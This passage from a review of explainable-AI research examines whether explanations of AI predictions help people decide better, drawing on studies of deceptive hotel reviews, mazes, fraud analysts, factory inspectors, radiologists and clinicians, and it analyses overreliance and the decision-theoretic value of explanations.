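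### Is familiarity the cause?

Wang and Yin's conclusion is about tasks on which people have different levels of expertise, but their study doesn't show that expertise made the difference. They compared recidivism with forest cover, which differ in many other ways, and didn't experimentally vary how much people knew about either subject.

A wrong recidivism prediction can keep someone in prison, so people may read explanations of it more carefully. Those explanations use a few everyday terms, which are easier to follow than the technical measurements in the forest explanations, even for someone who knows neither subject well. A visitor to the forest could check which trees grow there, but nobody can know for certain whether a defendant will reoffend. People may therefore expect an AI to be unsure about a defendant but not about a tree, which would directly affect one of the three criteria.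 People also have moral views about how courts should treat defendants.

Two studies come closer to testing familiarity itself. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) compared how people judged an AI's classifications in a familiar and an unfamiliar domain when the AI explained them with similar examples. In the unfamiliar domain, the examples helped people judge the AI's correct classifications but not its mistakes. This supports Wang and Yin's result and fits the idea that people need knowledge to notice a bad reason. But familiarity did not change people's trust in the system, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the effect.

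*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found partly contrary results. Participants judged whether a language model's solutions were correct, and the researchers grouped the results by how well participants knew each problem. Those who knew a problem well could check the solution without an explanation. Those with some familiarity did best when they saw arguments both for and against the solution. People who had no idea how to solve a problem also did much better with any of the explanations (the model's reasoning, a summary of it, or the arguments on both sides) than with the solution alone.

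So explanations can help people on subjects they know nothing about. One likely reason is that a worked solution, or an argument against it, supplies some of the knowledge a person needs to check the answer, while a list of feature scores for a patch of forest supplies almost none. If this is right, prior knowledge matters most when the explanation supplies little. However, people in this study sorted themselves into groups by what they knew rather than being assigned at random, and the problems they knew may also have been easier.

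A stronger test would keep the subject the same and change what people know about it. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), a study of trust in explanations, did this. The researchers taught computer science students, but not doctors, to tell male from female butterflies, which made the students the experts on that subject. As a check, they taught both groups about another subject. If students and doctors still differed there, something other than knowledge had to be responsible. A similar study of forest cover would teach half of the participants how altitude and soil affect which trees grow, then test whether feature contributions helped that half more than the other.

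## Deceptive reviews, product reviews and mazes: how much an explanation can add to the task

An explanation can raise team performance only if people who already see the AI's answer still make mistakes that the explanation could help them avoid. The number of such mistakes depends on the task. Explanations raised accuracy by about ten points in one experiment with online reviews and made almost no difference in another. A later reanalysis attributes the differing results to the room for improvement on each task, but the two experiments also compared explanations with different baselines.

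### Hotel reviews and an AI far better than people

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers had written the fake ones. The AI, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word, was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

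Without help, people correctly judged whether a review was genuine or fake 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Explanations shown without the AI's answer helped only slightly. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy to 61.9%. Adding two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake, raised it to 69.7%, and adding a heatmap of the ten words with the largest weights raised it to 72.5%.

This apparent success for explanations may only reflect people following the AI more often. Lai and Tan call the share of answers that match the AI's "trust", though it measures reliance. With the heatmap, it was 78.7%. Someone who followed the AI on a random 78.7% of the reviews and gave the opposite answer on the rest would be right 71.2% of the time, only 1.3 percentage points below the heatmap group. The group's scores imply that it followed about 79% of the AI's correct answers and 74% of its wrong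 ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Beer, books and law-school questions

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) pointed out that in eight earlier studies where explanations had improved team accuracy, including those on hotel reviews and food photographs, the AI alone would have done better than the team. In that situation, an explanation can look helpful just by persuading people to accept the AI's answers.

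They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was mostly positive, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In pilot studies, people working alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Each condition had about 100 participants. On the reviews, participants could not earn the larger bonuses by always following the AI.

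Every group with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Some groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were highlighted words supporting the AI's answer, or words supporting both possible answers in different colours. An adaptive version showed words for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote short arguments for the answers, because no automatic method produced reasonable ones.

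The teams achieved complementary performance on all three tasks, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence on any of them. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time in the main study. They reached 89% when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when also shown highlights for the AI's answer. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

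Book reviews were an exception, where the highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on books without help, and so learned to be wary of it. Participants received feedback after every answer, which would have helped them learn this.

Participants' opinions of the AI's help again did not match their accuracy. On the LSAT, 63% of those who saw adaptive explanations agreed that the AI helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

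### Working out the most an explanation could add

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose estimating how much explanations could improve performance on a task before testing them on people. Their method comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. A decision problem has a true state *s* that the person doesn't know, such as whether a review is fake. The person takes an action *a*, such as flagging the review, and receives a score *u*(*a*, *s*).

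For the reviews, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the average score equals accuracy. Other decisions need different scores, which can change how much an explanation is worth. In the paper's medical example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping the biopsy always scores 0.5.

The method compares people with an ideal reasoner, who knows the probability of each state given any piece of information and always takes the action with the highest expected score. If this reasoner sees information *V*, its average score is

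R(V) = E_v [ max_a E[ u(a, s) | V = v ] ].

That is, for each value *v* the information can take, find the best action and its expected score, then average over all the values. Four quantities follow from this:

- R(X) is the best expected score with the inputs X, here the text of the review.
- R(∅) = max_a E[u(a, s)] is the best score from base rates alone, which means giving the same answer every time. The difference R(X) − R(∅) is what Guo and colleagues call the theoretic value of explanation.
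- R(H) is the ideal reasoner's score if it sees only H, the decisions people make without the explanation. The difference R(X) − R(H) is the value left after what people already know.
- B is the average score of real people with the explanation, and B₀ is their score without it. The difference B − B₀ is the behavioral value, the effect that an experiment measures.

The theoretic value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. A study designer can use it to rule out tasks where an explanation could add little.

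Suppose half of 100 hotel reviews are fake, and the only useful clue is heavy use of "my" and "I", which appears in 40 of the fake reviews and 10 of the genuine ones. An ideal reasoner flags every review with the clue as fake and is right on 80 (40 fake and 40 genuine). People who see the AI's answer flag 31 of the fake reviews and 19 of the genuine ones, so they are right on 62. When a heatmap also highlights "my" and "I", they are right on 72. The second column below gives figures for an easier task, judging whether product reviews are positive.

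| Correct answers out of 100 (invented) | Hotel reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Base rates alone, R(∅) | 50 | 50 |
| Ideal reasoner with the text, R(X) | 80 | 92 |
| Theoretic value, R(X) − R(∅) | 30 | 42 |
| Ideal reasoner with people's decisions, R(H) | 62 | 89 |
| Value left, R(X) − R(H) | 18 | 3 |
| People without the explanation, then with it | 62, then 72 | 89, then 90 |
| Behavioral value, B − B₀ | 10 | 1 |

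The text contains more useful information in the product review task, but people already use nearly all of it. Even a perfect explanation could add only three points, so we can infer little about an explanation's quality from a one-point gain. In this example, R(H) equals people's own score. R(H) would be higher if people made consistent mistakes, because the ideal reasoner could correct for them.

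### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

In this framework, an explanation Z is something a fixed procedure computes from the input X and the model's prediction Ŷ. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Once *x* and *ŷ* are known, *z* is settled too, so learning it changes no probabilities:

P(s | x, ŷ, z) = P(s | x, ŷ).

With the same probabilities, the reasoner takes the same action and gets the same score, so R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ). If X contains everything the model used, the prediction adds nothing either. In the invented example, 40 of the 50 reviews full of "my" are fake, so such a review has an 80% chance of being fake whether or not the word is highlighted.

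An ordinary reader can still learn from the heatmap that the model gives "my" a lot of weight. The ideal reasoner has no use for this because it already knows how "my" relates to fake reviews. The proof also assumes that the person can see everything the explanation draws on. An explanation that mentioned a blood test the doctor had not seen could help even an ideal doctor.

Anyone who expects explanations to help is therefore assuming that people fall short of the ideal, which they do. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Some people miss useful information in the input, for example because they don't notice the pronouns, and an explanation may be easier for them to use than the full text. Others have accurate beliefs but don't reliably choose the best action. An explanation might help them judge whether the AI is right, and so decide when to adopt its answer.

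Someone who knows nothing about how inputs, predictions and true answers are related can get neither kind of help. They cannot judge an explanation unless it directly states something like the probability that the AI is right. This matches the result for forest cover, where people had little knowledge to check the AI's reasons against.

### Real and random heatmaps in the reanalysis

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to the hotel reviews and the two sets of product reviews. On hotel reviews, heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13) and examples raised it by 8 points (4 to 11). On product reviews, the effects of the explanations ranged from −2 to +1 points.

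Guo and colleagues explain the contrast by what people could do without explanations. On hotel reviews, people's decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left a lot to gain. On product reviews, an ideal reasoner who already knew people's decisions would have learned almost nothing more from most of the explanations. They say that their method would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the study.

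This account is plausible but calls for caution, because the forecast came after the results and counts only the information in the AI explanations themselves. Guo and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that counting only that information understates an explanation's potential, since an explanation can also help people get more information from the text.

They also left out the LSAT questions, where people had much more to gain. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised people's accuracy by about a fifth. If people working alone matched the pilot's 67%, that would bring them to about 80%, leaving 20 points to gain. Even so, adding explanations did not help significantly. An explanation can help only if the task leaves room for improvement, but having that room doesn't guarantee a benefit.

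The ceilings are rough estimates. Almost every review is unique, so an ideal reasoner who treated each text as a separate case would appear to be always right. To avoid this, the researchers group similar texts and check that the score still holds on data they set aside. Even so, their figures for hotel reviews imply a theoretic value of about 50 points, which would mean nearly perfect accuracy from the text, while the actual classifier was 87% accurate.

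Lai and Tan also showed one group heatmaps that highlighted ten randomly chosen words, and the results make it even harder to credit the explanations. In the reanalysis, these random heatmaps raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10), nearly as much as the examples did. At most about 3 of the real heatmap's 10 points can therefore come from which words it marked, and even that difference is uncertain because the two confidence intervals overlap. However, people followed the AI significantly more often with real heatmaps than with random ones (78.7% against 73.4%), so the choice of words had some influence on them.

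The size of the gain also depends on what the comparison group saw. In the reanalysis, the comparison group for hotel reviews saw the AI's answer but nothing about how reliable the AI was. Lai and Tan also tested a version that added one sentence saying the AI was approximately 87% accurate.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct answers | Compared with the answer alone | Compared with the answer and stated accuracy |
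|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61.9% | | −12.7 |
| Random heatmap | about 69% | about +7 | about −6 |
| Two similar reviews | 69.7% | +7.8 | −4.9 |
| Heatmap | 72.5% | +10.6 | −2.1 |
| Stated accuracy of 87% | 74.6% | +12.7 | |

The sentence about accuracy did slightly better than the real heatmap, although it was the same for every review and so could not help people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. Lai and Tan found that falsely describing the AI as 50% accurate also improved people's results compared with saying nothing. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant being right 5 times out of 10.

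Bansal and colleagues showed their comparison group the AI's confidence for each review. They chose this stricter baseline because most models can produce confidence scores, which usually have some relation to how likely the model is to be wrong. The two studies therefore differed in both task and comparison group, and either difference could help explain why one found a 10-point gain and the other found none. Lai and Tan's explanations would have seemed slightly harmful if they had been compared with showing people the AI's stated accuracy. Separating the effects of task and baseline would require running both tasks with both baselines.

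*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to describe what the heatmaps probably did, by splitting a team's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The researchers calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did but chooses the cases perfectly. Reliance loss is the ideal score minus this score, and discrimination loss is this score minus the participants' own.

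On hotel reviews, people too rarely followed an AI that was much better at the task than they were, so anything that made them follow it more often would reduce their reliance loss, even if it gave them no information about the review. There is little evidence that the real heatmaps also reduced discrimination loss. People who saw random heatmaps followed the AI significantly more often when it was right than when it was wrong, while those who saw real heatmaps did not. This difference between the two groups may be due to chance.

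### Mazes: checking an answer instead of working it out

Explanations should reduce discrimination loss more when they make the AI's errors easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five maze studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

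An ideal reasoner with unlimited patience would solve every maze without the path, but for real people a large maze takes effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh this effort against the reward for being right, and often choose to over-rely on the AI to save effort. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the problem.

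Checking the AI's path first, and solving the maze only if the path fails, saves time on average if checking takes less than *a* times as long as solving, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. If a maze takes 60 seconds to solve and the AI's path takes 15 seconds to trace, checking first takes 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 seconds on average. If an easy maze takes 5 seconds to solve and 4.5 to check, checking first takes 4.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.5 seconds, so ignoring the AI is quicker. People can also accept the AI's answer unchecked, which takes no time, so whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the reward for being right.

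The results mostly fit this account. The first study used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, and an exploratory analysis found that they also raised accuracy there. The researchers had expected a reduction in overreliance in the medium mazes too, but did not find a clear one. The estimated reduction grew with maze size, and the estimates for the small and medium mazes were too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit.

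The other studies changed the explanation and the reward:

- Some participants got the path in words ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to trace on the maze themselves. Overreliance was higher than with highlights in both medium and large mazes, and no different from giving no explanation.
- For one group, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in this group accepted a wrong answer, but it had only 15 people.
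- Raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance, with or without explanations.
- When people could choose between doing a maze with a highlighted path and doing it without one for more money, they gave up more money for the path in medium mazes than in small ones. They also gave up more for highlights than for written paths.

The highlighted and written paths contain exactly the same information about the AI's answer, but only the highlighted paths helped. Measuring explanation quality by overreliance would therefore give them different scores, even though they are equally accurate. The same highlighted path would also score differently in a small maze and a large one, and perhaps at different rates of pay.

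Vasconcelos and colleagues use their account to explain why explanations failed in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Judging whether a review is positive may have been too easy for an explanation to save any effort. People had plenty to gain on the LSAT questions, but following an explanation's argument may have taken as much effort as answering the question. Neither study measured the effort of checking an LSAT argument, so this remains a guess.

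The maze task was also unusually favourable to explanations. The researchers generated the paths so that every wrong answer came with a visible error. A real system can give a wrong answer with reasons that look fine. Some participants enjoyed the mazes, which may have made them more willing to check.

### Do explanations have to let people verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) generalize the lesson of the mazes in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Their standard for success is complementary performance, so an explanation doesn't meet it just by making people follow an AI that outperforms them more often.

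They compare the maze task to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding a way to colour a map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match can take a very long search, but anyone can check a coloured map by looking at each border. A path through a maze is also easier to check than to find.

Most explanations in XAI research don't show whether the AI's answer is right. For example, a film review may praise the special effects at length and then conclude that the film was terrible. If the AI calls the review positive and highlights the praise, the highlights don't show that the review is positive. But if someone asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to check the AI's answer. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the type of explanation doesn't determine whether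 it helps.

People can also sometimes verify only part of the AI's answer. If the AI's path goes through a wall, its reason is wrong, but there might be another path to the same exit. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, a valid path to one of them would not answer it. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest paths to all three.

To support their claim, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Teams achieved complementary performance in all five results where it did, which included the mazes and two question-answering tasks. They did not achieve it in 21 of the other 24. The remaining three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, showed complementary performance, but people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

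This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They classified the explanations for food photographs as not allowing it, although an ingredient list that names avocado when the plate holds apples does reveal a mistake. In many of the studies without verification, the AI was also much better than people, which makes complementary performance hard to achieve with any explanation.

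Guo and colleagues reject the claim. They argue that being able to verify an answer matters only insofar as the explanation itself reveals the true state, and that an explanation can also be useful because of how it relates to the input and the prediction. For example, it might show that the AI is less reliable than usual in a particular case, so people would know to rely on their own judgement.

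An explanation can help a person and an AI get more answers right together than either would alone, even if it doesn't verify any single answer. In an invented example, the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and the person in 70. The explanation highlights something odd in 20 of the cases, and the AI is right in only 8 of these, compared with 72 of the other 80. The person is right 70% of the time in both groups. If they use their own judgement in the 20 odd cases and follow the AI in the rest, they get 14 + 72 = 86 right.

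So verification isn't strictly necessary for complementary performance. Fok and Weld partly accept this. They give the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights a spot outside the lung, which should make a doctor suspicious. They also cite studies in which explanations exposed errors like this and the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. But they think such cases are rare, because an AI is often wrong for reasons that look plausible. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a careful person may then reject a correct answer.

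The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often explanations can help without allowing verification, and the reanalysis doesn't settle it. Heatmaps on the hotel reviews raised accuracy without letting anyone verify an answer, which seems to support Guo and colleagues. But random heatmaps provided most of that gain, and no team came close to the AI's 87% accuracy. A better test would use an AI about as accurate as people, show its confidence to all participants, and compare real explanations that don't allow verification with random ones.

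Both papers agree that an explanation's faithfulness matters less than its usefulness when someone is making a single decision. A path drawn by a separate maze-solving program would help people as much as one that showed how the AI actually chose its exit.

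## Fraud analysts, factory workers, radiologists and judges: studies with professionals

Most of the experiments described so far tested lay people on simplified tasks, but studies of professionals doing their own work also conflict. Two studies of the same three fraud analysts reached different conclusions, so lay participants and simplified tasks may not be the main reason the earlier results conflict.

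### The same fraud analysts, studied twice

A large online retailer uses a model to score every payment for fraud risk. The system approves payments with low scores and declines those with high scores, and professional analysts review the ones in between. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations of the score helped the analysts. The analysts first saw only the transaction details, then the score as well, and finally an explanation too. The explanations listed the six features that contributed most to the score. They came from three methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and TreeInterpreter, which works on models built from decision trees.

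The analysts were right on 62% of transactions when they saw only the details, 51% when they also saw the model's score, and 57 to 60% when they saw explanations too. The model made them faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover part of the lost accuracy.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) used the same analysts, retailer and explanation methods in a more realistic design. This time the score raised accuracy from 77% to 82%, and adding explanations left it at 81 to 83%. Neither the score nor the explanations made a significant difference to the main measure, the revenue lost through wrong decisions. The score cut the average decision time from 79 seconds to 51, and explanations added back 6 to 16 seconds.

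The two studies disagree less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They write that the earlier study attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran that study, report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The studies disagree more clearly about the score itself, which lowered accuracy in one and raised it in the other.

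### Which design change made the difference?

| | 2021 study | 2024 study | Could it explain the reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: share of fraud | 50%, set artificially | 15%, the real rate | Yes, if it changed how the analysts judged |
| Metric | Accuracy and error rates | Revenue lost through wrong decisions | No |
| Task: available choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst | Probably not, as analysts passed on only 1 to 6% |
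| Inference: transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 | Yes, because small samples leave more to chance |
| Inference: control conditions | Details only, score only | Also explanations with random or irrelevant features | No, but they help to interpret the result |
| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every condition | Possibly |
| Interviews | None | With all three analysts, afterwards | No |

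The table below compares the two studies under the same assumptions, using their published error rates. The accuracy figures assume that half of all transactions are fraudulent, as in the 2021 study. The lost revenue figures use the 2024 study's formula and assume that 15% of transactions are fraudulent and that all transactions are worth the same amount.

| | Details only | With score | With score and explanation |
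|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 2021 | 62% | 51% | 57–60% |
| Accuracy, 2024 | 65% | 69% | 64–65% |
| Revenue lost, 2021 | 11.6% | 13.8% | 11.5–12.4% |
| Revenue lost, 2024 | 10.5% | 9.1% | 9.7–10.3% |

On both measures, the score made results worse in 2021 and better in 2024, and explanations undid some or all of its effect each time. So neither the new metric nor the arithmetic effect of having fewer frauds in the sample can have caused the reversal. Either the analysts judged transactions differently in the two studies, or the differences are due to chance.

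Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may do worse on a sample that is half fraud. A score developed for the normal mix of transactions might also understate the risk in such a sample, so analysts who trusted it would approve more fraud. This could explain why the share of frauds caught in the 2021 study fell from 36% to 25% once analysts saw the score. But it doesn't explain why they also blocked more legitimate transactions.

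The questions may also have affected the results. In the 2021 study, analysts answered questions only after seeing explanations, which could have made them read the explanations more closely, as thinking aloud may have done in the food study.

Chance is also a plausible explanation. With 200 transactions, the margin of error on accuracy is about 7 percentage points in either direction. The 2024 study had more transactions but only about 75 frauds per condition, so the share of frauds caught is uncertain by about 11 points. Both studies also ran the conditions in a fixed order, starting with the details alone, so any effect of practice can't be separated from the effects of the score and the explanations.

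Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly trivial design choices can produce misleading results. The two studies support this warning, but they can't show which choice mattered because several changed at once. Running the 2024 procedure with both fraud rates would be a better test.

### Measuring money instead of accuracy

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, but a retailer loses more by approving a fraudulent order for a laptop than by blocking a legitimate order for socks. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore used Percent Dollar Regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With their estimates for this retailer, it is

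(0.8 × value of legitimate transactions blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate transactions).

The 4 in the denominator is the sale plus future purchases worth three times as much. Blocking a legitimate customer loses the sale half the time and the future purchases a tenth of the time, which gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. The cost of an approved fraud includes the lost goods, fees, and the risk of attracting more fraud.

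An analyst who approved all of 100 transactions of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, would be right 85% of the time, better than the real analysts did in any condition. But the retailer would lose 15 × $300 = $4,500 out of a possible $34,000, or 13%, compared with 8.9% for the real analysts with the score. Analysts who saw LIME's explanations likewise had the highest accuracy in the study (83.2%) and the highest loss (11.6%), although the difference in loss was not significant.

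A measure like this is more useful to the retailer than accuracy, but it is more specific to one workplace. The weights are estimates, and another shop would need different ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried a range of weights, and none produced a significant difference between conditions. But the analysts said in interviews that managers often change their goals, depending on the client and the time of year. Black Friday, for example, may call for faster reviews. The same explanation could then become better or worse by the company's own standard, even if the model and the analysts stayed the same.

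The study's negative result also doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or harm from the SHAP explanations. The 90% confidence interval for revenue lost ran from 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone and from 7.8% to 11.6% with the explanations.

The analysts' opinions were again a poor guide to the quality of their decisions. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 27 to 36% of the time with explanations. They were less confident when the explanations listed random or irrelevant features, but their decisions were about as good.

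In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023), Martin, Chen and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained information the analysts could have used. They trained models to detect fraud from what the analysts had seen, with or without explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve the models' results. This fits the proof by Guo and colleagues that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has both. But a trained model can process all 112 features of a transaction at once, while a hurried analyst might benefit from having six pointed out. The simulation therefore can't rule out that explanations help by directing analysts' attention.

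### Heatmaps on circuit boards and chest X-rays

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found clear benefits in two preregistered experiments, whose hypotheses they had published in advance. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the other, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which had at least one.

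All participants saw a score from 0 to 100, where a low score meant the AI suspected a defect or lesion. A random half also saw a heatmap of the image areas that led to the score. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of problems found and the share of problem-free images passed. With this measure, participants could not score well by passing every image.

| | Boards: score only | Boards: with heatmap | X-rays: score only | X-rays: with heatmap |
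|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| AI followed when right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| AI overruled when wrong | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Factory workers took about 5 seconds per board and radiologists about 10 seconds per X-ray, with or without the heatmaps.

In the factory, heatmaps helped workers follow more of the AI's correct predictions and overrule more of its wrong ones, as the researchers had hoped. Of the workers with heatmaps, 73% did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

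The radiologists' gain came from fewer false alarms. They found the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, but the figures imply that they correctly cleared about 77% of the lesion-free X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without, or about four fewer false alarms per radiologist. But they also overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, so the heatmaps made them agree with the AI more whether it was right or wrong. This mostly helped because this AI was usually right. Senoner and colleagues say in their discussion that experts with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this is true only of the factory workers.

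Both experiments provide little evidence about the AI's mistakes. The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only 5 of the 200 boards and 5 of the 50 X-rays. The seven-point fall in overruling among radiologists therefore amounts to an average of about a third of an X-ray per person.

Radiologists working with the AI and its heatmaps had slightly higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone (83.8% against 82.2%), but lower plain accuracy (about 79% against 90%). However, the AI missed two of the seven X-rays with lesions, which is a more serious error than sending a healthy patient for another scan. The radiologists seem to have accepted extra false alarms to avoid such misses.

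The comparison groups may also have made the benefit look larger. Nobody told the participants how accurate the AI was. Factory workers who saw only the score did much worse than the AI, partly because they overruled correct predictions. In the hotel-review experiment, one sentence stating the AI's accuracy improved results slightly more than a heatmap did. Telling these participants the AI's accuracy might have produced some of the same gain, especially in the factory.

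Both tasks suit heatmaps unusually well. The participant has to decide whether something is visible in a picture, and the heatmap shows where to look. A worker who sees the AI highlight a missing component can check that spot against a reference photograph of a faultless board, which takes far less effort than searching the whole board. By contrast, a fraud analyst who learns that the time since the last purchase raised the score still has to decide whether that is suspicious.

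Heatmaps don't always help specialists read medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps brought it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

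### Explaining a model that is biased or wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would keep a biased model from misleading clinicians. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Two cases came without AI predictions, to measure how accurate the clinicians were unaided. Six came with predictions, some from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

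Accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the standard model and explanations than without AI. Senoner and colleagues attributed 1.5 of those points to the explanations. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. A study could therefore have reported a small success for explainable AI or a failure when clinicians most needed the explanations, depending on whether it used only the standard model or only the biased one.

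Senoner and colleagues suggest that seeing a biased model made clinicians trust the AI less, which would explain why the gain from explanations was smaller than in their own experiments. The task may also matter. A highlighted area can show a radiologist where a possible lesion is, but it doesn't identify which of three diseases is making a patient breathless. That judgement also depends on symptoms and other information not in the image.

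*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used a mock-up algorithm and included only cases where its advice was correct. Agreeing with the AI was therefore the same as being right, so anything that made people agree more would raise their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that an explanation could do well under these conditions and still do harm with a real model that makes mistakes.

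*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of 68 studies of heatmaps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly influenced the results, while factors related to the explanations had "surprisingly little impact". Benefits were less common when people had to judge the image than when the task was about the AI. More studies found no effect than found a benefit, and harmful effects were not unusual. People tended to infer from a heatmap that the AI was right, even when it was wrong or uncertain.

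If this is right, a researcher comparing two heatmaps to see which is better may learn more about the AI they come with than about the heatmaps. The clinicians' results fit this, because replacing the standard model with a biased one changed accuracy by well over ten points, while adding explanations to the standard model changed it by 1.5. But the review covers many kinds of studies and reports that results varied greatly, both within and between them. It also found limited evidence on how the type of user affects the result.

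Making explanations easier to use doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The AI was right about 14 of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another could consult a dashboard of explanations, and a third could ask a chatbot based on a language model about the same evidence. The paper calls the participants operators, but they needed only experience with AI or machine learning to take part, so they may never have worked with drones.

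| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Decisions that matched the AI's | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The dashboard and the chatbot both improved accuracy, but they also made people much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Always following the AI would have given 70% correct decisions, so most of the improvement could have come from people following it more often. Participants trusted the two about equally and rated the chatbot slightly more useful, but those using the chatbot gave up correct answers more often.

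The researchers had also arranged the alerts so that the AI's stated confidence did not indicate whether it was right, because they wanted participants to use the explanations instead. This makes the test harder than working with a system whose confidence is informative. People might keep more of their correct answers if they could see when the AI was unsure.

### Judges who ignored the explanation

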